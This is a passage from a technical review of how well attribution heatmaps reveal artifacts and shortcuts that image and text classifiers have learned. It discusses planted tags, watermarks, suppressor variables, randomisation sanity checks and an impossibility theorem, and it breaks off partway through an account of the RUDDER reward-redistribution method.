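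Some of the false alarms may be partly correct, because a tag with a score below 0.1 rarely changes the predicted class but could still contribute to the output. Either way, a bright tag is only a reason to run an intervention test.

For the blur, known-artifact detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35. Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands, so the size of this failure is uncertain. Some failure is expected because a heatmap marks locations, while a blur is a property of the whole background. Even if a heatmap put all its relevance on the background, users could not tell from it that the background was blurred.

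### An artifact can be unknown but in plain view

An artifact is unknown if the user doesn't suspect it, but it may still appear in the images she inspects. The horse tag was unknown for almost a decade, yet it was in about a fifth of the horse photographs. A random sample of 20 of them has only about a 1% chance of containing no tag, so a user could come across one without having any hypothesis about tags.

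The cause-for-concern measure uses only images without the artifact. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also inspect images with the artifact and notice that the heatmap marks it. Their measure suits an engineer who has the model but not its training data, and whose own hospital uses no tags, but it does not suit searches through the training data like those by Lapuschkin's and Anders's groups.

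A heatmap of an image cannot point to an artifact that the image lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The paper's method found the patch by tracing the prediction back to regions of the most influential training images, but this requires access to those images.

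The numbers don't clearly support the pessimistic conclusion, even for the engineer without training data. Except for guided backpropagation, the cause-for-concern values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale. The defective model's heatmaps therefore looked rather different from the normal model's, and under this measure such a difference should count as a warning.

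But the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, so she could not see the difference. Even if she could, it might not mean anything, because two normal networks trained from different random starting weights may also produce different heatmaps. The paper's tables don't include that comparison. The values for the blur are lower still, at 0.22 to 0.38 for the same three methods, which taken literally would make the blur easier to notice than the tag. It is hard to draw any conclusion from this measure.

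Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested the situation in which the images do contain the artifact. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark oblique edge in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The test images had the artifact at the same rate, so the networks' test results got better as their reliance on it grew. For each heatmap, the researchers computed

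$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{artifact pixels among the 10\% of pixels with the highest scores}}{\text{all artifact pixels}}$$

A good method should score near 0 when the network had no artifact to learn from, and higher the more the network relies on one. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its decision on a map it generates for each disease, had the best balance overall. Guided backpropagation, the best method in Adebayo and colleagues' test of known artifacts, scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artifact. Together, these results suggest that it marks conspicuous objects whether or not the model uses them.

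Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding false reliance on an artifact. Their test made detection easier by scoring only images in which adding the artifact changed the prediction. They also computed the scores from the artifact's known position, without requiring a person to notice it.

### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied directly to Adebayo's group. They train a second network to classify explanations by whether they came from a defective or a normal model. The EDS is this classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

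For each artifact, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They trained the classifier to recognise defective models from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each kind with new images.

They first tried the measures on made-up heatmaps for which they knew the right result. The ideal heatmaps marked a planted stripe for the defective model and the object for the normal one, and the random ones were pure noise. The EDS was 0.823 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.512 for the noise. The cause for concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The SSIM scale also doesn't carry over between experiments, since random pictures were supposed to score far below 0.1 and here scored almost 1.

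They then tested IG on two collections of computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The artifacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. "Clean, other classes" means pictures that neither contain the artifact nor belong to the class it marks.

| Artifact | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, clean, other classes | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, clean, other classes |
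|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

As the last column shows, a heatmap of a clean picture from an unrelated class was almost always enough to identify a defective model, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person do so.

This refutes the idea that heatmaps of clean images contain no information about the artifact, but it doesn't help the engineer. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same defect it was meant to detect, and anyone who can train 70 defective models on purpose already knows the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues say that the classifier needs "sufficient prior knowledge". It may also respond to side effects of training a model on the artifact. For example, a network that can recognise one class by a stripe may learn less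 about shapes, which could alter its heatmaps everywhere. Those changes would indicate a defective model but wouldn't help the engineer identify the stripe as the cause.

### Planted words

In text, the results depend so much on the model that no method can be recommended in general. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels accordingly. They used three kinds of shortcut:

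- a single word that determines the label
- a word that determines the label only if a second word is also present
- two words whose order determines the label

The last two imitate real cases. For instance, film review classifiers have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and make little use of the rest of the review, although "3" means nothing by itself.

The researchers trained BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Both correctly classified at least 99.7% of the texts containing a shortcut when the training data included the planted words, but 50% when it didn't, so the planted words must have caused the difference.

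Precision is the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the very top, looking at one word for the first kind of shortcut and two for the others. These are the results for short film reviews:

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: two words | BERT: order | LSTM: single word | LSTM: two words | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
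| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| IG, placeholder words as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.)

The gradient is nearly perfect for BERT but misses half of the planted words in the harder cases for the LSTM. Gradient times input is better for the LSTM but poor for BERT. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list. Averaging this list instead of taking its length as a vector lowers the gradient's precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets.

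For BERT, IG from a zero baseline gives the same results as gradient times input, probably because BERT normalises the word representations first. Scaling them towards zero then changes little, so the words rank in much the same order along IG's path.

A sensitivity score did best on BERT. In principle, someone looking for an artifact wants to know each word's contribution, but to find the artifact they only need a score that ranks it high. Scores that add up correctly can still rank the wrong word first.

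Bastings and colleagues propose a procedure for a user who suspects a kind of shortcut but doesn't know which words are involved. The user plants an artificial shortcut of that kind, trains a model of the same design, checks which attribution method finds the shortcut, and then applies that method to the real model. This is a sensible approach when the artifact is only partly known, but it requires extra training and works only if the real shortcut resembles the planted one. All the results come from one training run per model, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

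### What people make of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on artifacts and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that somebody has defined with example pictures. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

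| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the groups that weren't told about possible artifacts conclusively rejected the defective model. Of the groups that were told, only the TCAV group did. TCAV has an advantage in this test because somebody must choose an artifact as a concept before TCAV can score it.

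All three explanations did help the uninformed groups, lowering their median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Uninformed people with SmoothGrad rated the normal model one point higher than the defective one, while those without explanations rated both the same. It is demanding to expect people to reject a model outright when they have no reason to suspect a fault. With SmoothGrad, the warning did not change the median ratings. Oddly, people who had the warning but no explanation preferred the defective model. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and differences of one point may partly be chance.

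The user study tested only one attribution method, SmoothGrad, which measures sensitivity. Participants judged explanations of individual images, whereas SpRAy sorts thousands of heatmaps before a person sees any. The study therefore supports doubts about showing users heatmaps one at a time, but it did not test whether a systematic search would have exposed the tag.

Doctors had similar trouble in a randomised study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from case descriptions with the help of an AI model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received explanations with the predictions, while 231 received predictions alone. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with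 them. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians could see this evidence but mostly failed to act on it. However, they were trying to diagnose a patient, and an auditor looking for faults in the model might read the same heatmap more critically.

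More explanation can even make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes.

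Each participant reviewed eight candidates. Those who saw only a candidate's profile, the decision and some background on the model reported problems with race or gender more often than those who also saw accurate but irrelevant statistics, and 12 of these 28 people did so. Participants with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Nobody described the rule completely. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have revealed the use of race and gender, so they tested how persuasive explanatory material is, not how accurate attributions are.

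## Whether heatmaps reflect what the model learned

A heatmap might highlight a watermark because the network learned to rely on it, which is the usual interpretation, or simply because watermarks are pale and full of sharp edges. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations, focusing mainly on the finding about the horse tag.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

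The researchers collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and designed a translucent white logo as a watermark that they could lay over a picture. They then trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had it, and in the third setting no picture did.

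To show that the first group of networks used the watermark, the researchers tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, which is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture:

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
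| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data lost 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, while those trained on balanced data did about equally well in every test. Only the first group had learned a shortcut, so useful heatmaps should differ between the two groups.

Clark and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on the watermarked area $W$, compared with the whole picture of $D$ pixels:

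$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |R_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

A value of 1 means that the area got no more than its share. They computed this for each test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. The methods were IG, Gradient SHAP (which approximates Shapley values from gradients), deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) and two versions of LRP. One used the epsilon rule. The other, called weighted LRP below, multiplies positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for their deep network. These are the averages for dogs with the watermark:

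| Training pictures | Deconvolution | IG | Gradient SHAP | Epsilon LRP | Weighted LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.36 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| Balanced | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| No watermarks | 1.72 | 2.31 | 2.26 | 2.17 | 2.87 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures scored between 0.97 and 1.24. Across all three settings, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained 2 to 3%.

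For comparison, the researchers ran an edge filter over the pictures. The filter uses no network; it adds up each pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. It still gave the watermark on the dog pictures a relative importance of 1.58, close to the values from the attribution methods. They conclude that a feature's salience (its brightness or contrast) in the test picture affects its attribution far more than anything the network learned.

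### How much the comparison proves

The 3% figure understates the difference between the networks. The calculation pools pictures with and without a watermark, so the watermark's presence already accounts for most of the variation. Clark and colleagues include the unmarked pictures because, if a watermark in a fixed place indicates a dog, its absence indicates a cat, and the empty area should matter too. But a heatmap would then have to highlight something that isn't in the picture.

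The averages and standard errors in their supplement allow a rough calculation for the watermarked pictures alone. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10 to 20% of the variation in their scores, with weighted LRP at the top of the range. Someone who knew both averages for weighted LRP and the score of one watermarked dog could guess which kind of training the network had and be right about 70% of the time. That is better than chance but a poor basis for rejecting a model, and a real auditor doesn't know the averages.

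The watermark's scores were highest for the networks trained without watermarks, and these scores may be partly correct. The networks' AUROC dropped from 89.8% to 87.1% when half the test pictures had the watermark, and to 84.7% when most of the dogs did. The unfamiliar mark therefore influenced their output, apparently towards "cat", and a correct contribution score would reflect that, though it wouldn't show whether the influence came from a shortcut or from unfamiliarity. Weighted LRP scores ranged from 1.62 to 2.87 across the three kinds of network on the same pictures, whereas the edge filter gives identical results for all three. The paper's statement that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" therefore goes too far.

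The formula also uses absolute values, so it ignores the sign of each score. Suppose four watermark pixels have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in one network and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in another. The mean absolute score is 1 in both, but the watermark contributes 4 to the output of the first network and nothing to the output of the second. Networks with balanced training might well resemble the second case. Adding up the signed scores over the watermark would have tested this, and completeness justifies reading that sum as the watermark's contribution to the output.

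It is also unclear how far the result applies to the horse classifier, which used Fisher vectors and was not a convolutional network. If LRP highlighted bright lettering regardless of the model, the tag should also have stood out in the deep network's heatmap of the same photograph, but that heatmap lay mostly on the horse and rider. Similarly, Kauffmann and colleagues found the garbage-truck logo only in CLIP's heatmaps, and CLIP was the only model whose accuracy then suffered because of the logo. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also tested the horse classifier by cutting the tag out of images and pasting it into others, so their conclusion didn't depend on the heatmap.

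The experiment does undermine the claim that a bright watermark in a heatmap shows a learned shortcut, unless such a test has been done. When Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern of variation from the heatmaps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures, the watermark was clearly visible in it for every method and training setting. An automated search like SpRAy could therefore return a distinct cluster of watermarked pictures even for a network that had learned no shortcut from them. A published reply from LRP's developers is hard to find.

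### Reversed colours and altered brightness

The watermark is brighter than its surroundings and full of edges. To find out which property raises the scores, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. Reversing the code doesn't change how the pictures look or the edge filter's absolute values, and the accuracies were nearly identical. But epsilon LRP and Gradient SHAP now assigned less attribution to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. So did IG, except in networks trained without watermarks, where it showed no clear shift. Deconvolution and weighted LRP still tended to assign more to the watermarked area.

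Part of this follows from the formulas. Suppose the output is $f = 2x$ for a pixel of brightness $x = 0.9$. Gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 1.8. In the reversed code, the pixel has the value $u = 1 - x = 0.1$ and the same function is $f = 2 - 2u$, so the score is −0.2. The output is still 1.8, but the score leaves out the constant 2. IG with a baseline of zero gives the same two scores, because zero means black in one code and white in the other. With a black baseline in both codes, IG gives 1.8 both times.

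The experiment therefore shows how much a default baseline matters. This fault is somewhat different from attraction to salient objects, but it is no less serious in practice, because whether a watermark appears in the heatmap should not depend on which end of the brightness scale a programmer labelled zero.

A second study altered the brightness of whole pictures. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks learned the brightness shortcut even more readily. After confounded training, their AUROC was 96.8% on confounded test pictures and 64.3% on balanced ones.

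Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the attribution in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, in every training setting. A heatmap that reflected the shortcut should have given lightness more weight in both, since darkness was as informative as brightness. Only deconvolution did this, and only for the networks with confounded training. It is one of the methods that don't multiply the slope by the pixel's value, which fits the calculation above.

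*Feature salience* tested one basic network design per study and used every method's default settings. An earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), had similar results on three types of network. The attribution methods it compared often failed to do significantly better than random scores or edge detection.

### Suppressor variables

These studies treat a feature as important only if it is informative about the class, but other features can also improve a model's predictions. For example, a suppressor variable has no statistical association with the label, yet the model can use it to remove noise from another feature that is associated with the label.

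Take an X-ray in which the brightness of a spot, $x_1$, depends on both the disease and the exposure. The spot is one unit above the exposure level in a sick patient and one unit below it in a healthy one. The empty background, $x_2$, shows only the exposure, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A model that computes $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right:

| Patient | Exposure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attributions |
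|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Sick | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | (3, −2) |
| Healthy | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| Healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | (1, −2) |

The background takes the same values for sick and healthy patients, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The spot alone gives at most 75% accuracy, because a value of 1 occurs in both groups. The model needs the background to interpret the spot. Gradient times input, basic LRP, IG and the Shapley value (the last two with a baseline of zero) all give the background a score of −2 in the overexposed pictures. In the last row, that is the largest score in absolute value.

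The structure of this example comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They go on to a version with random noise in both features, where $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

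so it uses the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, it gives $x_2$ a weight of −0.63 for every 1 on $x_1$. Wilming and colleagues derive the scores of many popular methods for this classifier and find that most of them assign importance to $x_2$. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), measured many methods on artificial data and found that they performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) recalls an earlier proof that, for linear models, the scores of gradient methods, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition come down to the weights, and the weights include the suppressor's.

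Intervention tests don't resolve this question either. Setting the background to 0 in the last row of the table changes the output from −1 to 1, so the model classifies the healthy patient as "sick". An auditor could easily conclude that the model relies on an artifact in the background. Wilming and colleagues make the same point about pixel flipping, a common check that removes features and measures how much the model's performance drops. In their example, pixel flipping gives a heatmap a better score for marking the suppressor.

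The data can show whether a feature is an artifact or a suppressor, because only an artifact is associated with the label. An older technique, the pattern method, uses this difference by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the X-ray example, the covariance is 1 for the spot and 0 for the background. However, the method is for linear models, and in a photograph it is hard to say which "feature" to test.

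A score of −2 for the background correctly describes how the model reached its output, because the model did subtract 2. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as a sign that the model has learned something it shouldn't have. Removing the model's access to the background, for instance with ClArC, would in this case make a perfect classifier worse. Clark and colleagues warn of this for watermarks that a network uses only to recover the picture underneath. Suppression probably wasn't the main cause of their own results, however, because the watermark's scores were lowest after balanced training, where subtracting it would have helped a network most.

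### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A more basic requirement is that a heatmap should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, several years before Adebayo's experiments with planted tags. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Once all the weights are random, the network retains nothing it learned about birds, so its heatmap of a bird should not resemble the original.

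The gradient passed the test, as did GradCAM, which marks regions by the activity of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, however many layers the researchers scrambled. This helps explain why it marked planted tags whether or not the network relied on them.

For IG and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. After they had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was similar. When they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation between the rankings before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the heatmap of a white digit on a black background always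 has the shape of the digit. The relative-importance formula in *Feature salience* removes the signs, which are mainly where the network's learning shows.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. The networks had learned nothing that carried over to new pictures, but their IG maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might accept them as genuine.

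The researchers also explain why some maps resemble the output of an edge detector. In a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a picture, applies a rectified linear unit at each position and adds up the results, the slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the slope there is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the slope, which makes edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

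The 2018 tests did not include LRP. Epsilon LRP is close to gradient times input in networks of rectified linear units, so it probably behaves in a similar way. The positive-only rule has a further weakness, because relevance can lose all trace of the output it started from. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. This is what happens to relevance that starts at one output or the other:

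| Layers passed | Starting from output 1 | Starting from output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer averages the relevance with positive shares that add up to 1. Repeated averaging removes differences, so after five layers the two explanations are practically the same. Randomising the top layer would only change the starting mixture, so it would hardly affect the heatmap. The basic rule avoids this because its shares can be negative or larger than 1. In real networks the shares vary from layer to layer and many are zero, which can slow this convergence.

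In 2020, Sixt and colleagues analysed convergence problems in LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the related method DeepLIFT. Wilming and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't take the model's input data into account. Convergence could affect the Atari heatmaps, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only rule in the upper layers. If the relevance converged there, the heatmap for "left" would have looked much like the heatmap for "right".

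### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of the trained network and a poor map of the random one may both mark that object, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because its maps concentrated on the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

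The new result only partly resolves the doubts about guided backpropagation. It shows that the method's maps can depend on what the network learned, but the old result shows that they sometimes don't, and a user can't tell which applies to a new dataset.

Other results agree better with the original ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps of every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT. For IG, randomizing the last layer reduced the rank correlation to nearly zero.

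Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because a program that ignored the network and printed fresh random scores each time would pass perfectly. The result also depends on the similarity measure, as it did in the planted-artifact studies. Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests only as a way to rule methods out before use.

### An impossibility theorem

The experiments so far leave open whether a better attribution method could avoid these failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method that satisfies two popular axioms can be relied on for one important kind of question.

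A user may want to know whether the output $f$ would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all, if feature $j$ changed by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The axioms are completeness, here relative to the average output over a set of baselines, and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and the usual version of SHAP satisfy both axioms.

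The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the baselines must include some values of the feature more than $\delta$ away from its current value, which a black baseline usually does. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current input with linear pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large networks of rectified linear units can do this.

Now let A and B be any two ways in which the output might react to the feature near the input, such as "rises" and "stays flat". A user sees the attributions and decides between A and B by some rule. Let $p_A$ be the lowest probability with which the rule recognises a model of type A, taken over all such models, and $p_B$ the same for type B. Then

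$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature whose value is 1, a baseline of 0 and changes of up to 0.1. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the method does internally. Consider five models, each of which continues in a straight line from 0.9 back to its value at 0:

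| Between 0.9 and 1.1 | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: $f = x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls: $f = 2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat: $f = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat: $f = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises: $f = x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same score, but each behaves differently near the input. The third and fourth behave identically there but have different scores. The output can be sensitive to a feature with a score of 0, as in the last row.

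With many features, a model can be a sum of functions like these, and linearity lets us calculate each score separately. So for any A and B, there are two models with the same score $\varphi$, one that fits A and one that fits B. If the user's rule answers "B" with probability $h(\varphi)$, it is right about the first model with probability $1 - h(\varphi)$ and about the second with probability $h(\varphi)$. These add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about A and about B can't add up to more than 1.

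The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient answers the question correctly by definition for sufficiently small changes, though it can mislead about larger ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP either, because LRP has no baseline, but LRP also has no comparable guarantee of giving the right answer.

### Whether trained networks are that bad

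A worst case over all possible networks may have little to do with the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues respond in two ways. They first consider the simple models $f = a x^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. (The proof takes the mean of the baseline to be zero, a condition missing from the stated result. Without it the error rate can be much lower.)

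They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three collections of small images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted the change. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

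The image results are the least relevant to finding artifacts because each "feature" was a single pixel. Users don't expect to predict the effect of one pixel from a heatmap, and a watermark covers hundreds of them. The theorem also applies to groups of pixels, but only for small changes around the current input. Erasing a tag is a large change, and completeness is more useful for that. If the baseline is the same photograph with the tag cut out, IG gives every pixel outside the tag a score of zero because those pixels equal their baseline values. The scores on the tag then add up to the exact effect of removing it, but the user could get the same total by running the model on both photographs and subtracting the outputs.

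Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct questioning. Suppose a user wants to know whether changes of up to $\delta$ in a feature can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and knows that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the feature. The user tries $n$ random values within the range and looks for a reaction. In the researchers' formulation, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

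$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\,\delta}\right)^n$$

For an output change of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, and five tries detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together. The researchers estimate that detecting over 90% of such effects takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark.

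That figure is for searching every combination of small changes to the ten pixels. Testing a particular suspicion takes far less computation. For example, testing the effect of cutting a tag out of each of a hundred photographs takes two hundred runs. The user has to know which tag to cut out, however, and the theorem doesn't rule out using a heatmap to find it.

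## RUDDER: redistributing a delayed reward

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) designed *RUDDER* ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), a well-known algorithm that uses attributions to divide a delayed reward instead of a picture. They revised the paper in January 2019 and published it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The method for dividing the reward changed between versions, so it takes some care to work out which results support which attribution method.

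### Paying each step for the change in the prediction

The return predictor $g$ is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It trains on finished episodes and learns to predict, at every step, the return of the whole episode. Each step then earns the change in the prediction:

$$R_{t+1} = g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t) - g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t-1)$$

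The prediction before the first step counts as 0. Suppose an agent starts in a room, takes a key, lights a lamp and opens a door, and receives a single reward of 10 at the end:

| | Start | Take key | Light lamp | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Payment | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

These predictions are exactly right if the agent currently takes the key in 40% of episodes, opens the door in half of those, and can't open it without the key. The agent then earns 10 in a fifth of all episodes, or 2 on average. The lamp makes no difference to the expected reward, so it gets no credit.

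The same predictor also divides the return of failed episodes:

| Episode | Start | Key | Lamp | Door | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, opens door | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Takes key, leaves door shut | 2 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Leaves key behind | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent still gets 3 for taking the key, even though the episode ended with nothing. The original reward would have given it no credit for this good move.

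The redistributed rewards add up to the last prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. The method resembles the Shapley value, but it uses only one order of the inputs, the order in which the steps happened. One pass through the episode is therefore enough to compute all the redistributed rewards.

The last prediction may differ from the true return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore add a correction after the end of the episode:

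$$R_{T+2} = \text{return} - g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } T)$$

If the last prediction in the example were 9, the redistributed rewards would be 2, 3, 0 and 4, and the correction would be 1. The correction also accounts for chance. If an episode ends with a 50% chance of winning 1,000, a perfect predictor outputs 500, and the correction is either $+500$ or $-500$. The earlier redistributed rewards are the same in either case.

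In the first version, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead multiplied every contribution by the true return divided by the predicted return. This also gives the right total, but it has the same weakness as the basic LRP rule. If the predicted return is 0.5 and the true return is 10, every contribution becomes twenty times larger.

### The three theorems

**Redistribution keeps the optimal policies.** This property, called return equivalence, holds because the correction restores the return of every episode and redistribution doesn't change how likely each episode is under a given policy.

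**A redistribution is optimal exactly when each expected payment equals a difference of Q-values.** "Optimal" here means that after any step, the agent can expect no further reward on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write the expected future reward as

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{t+2} + \dots + R_{T+1} \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

and prove that it is zero at every step if and only if

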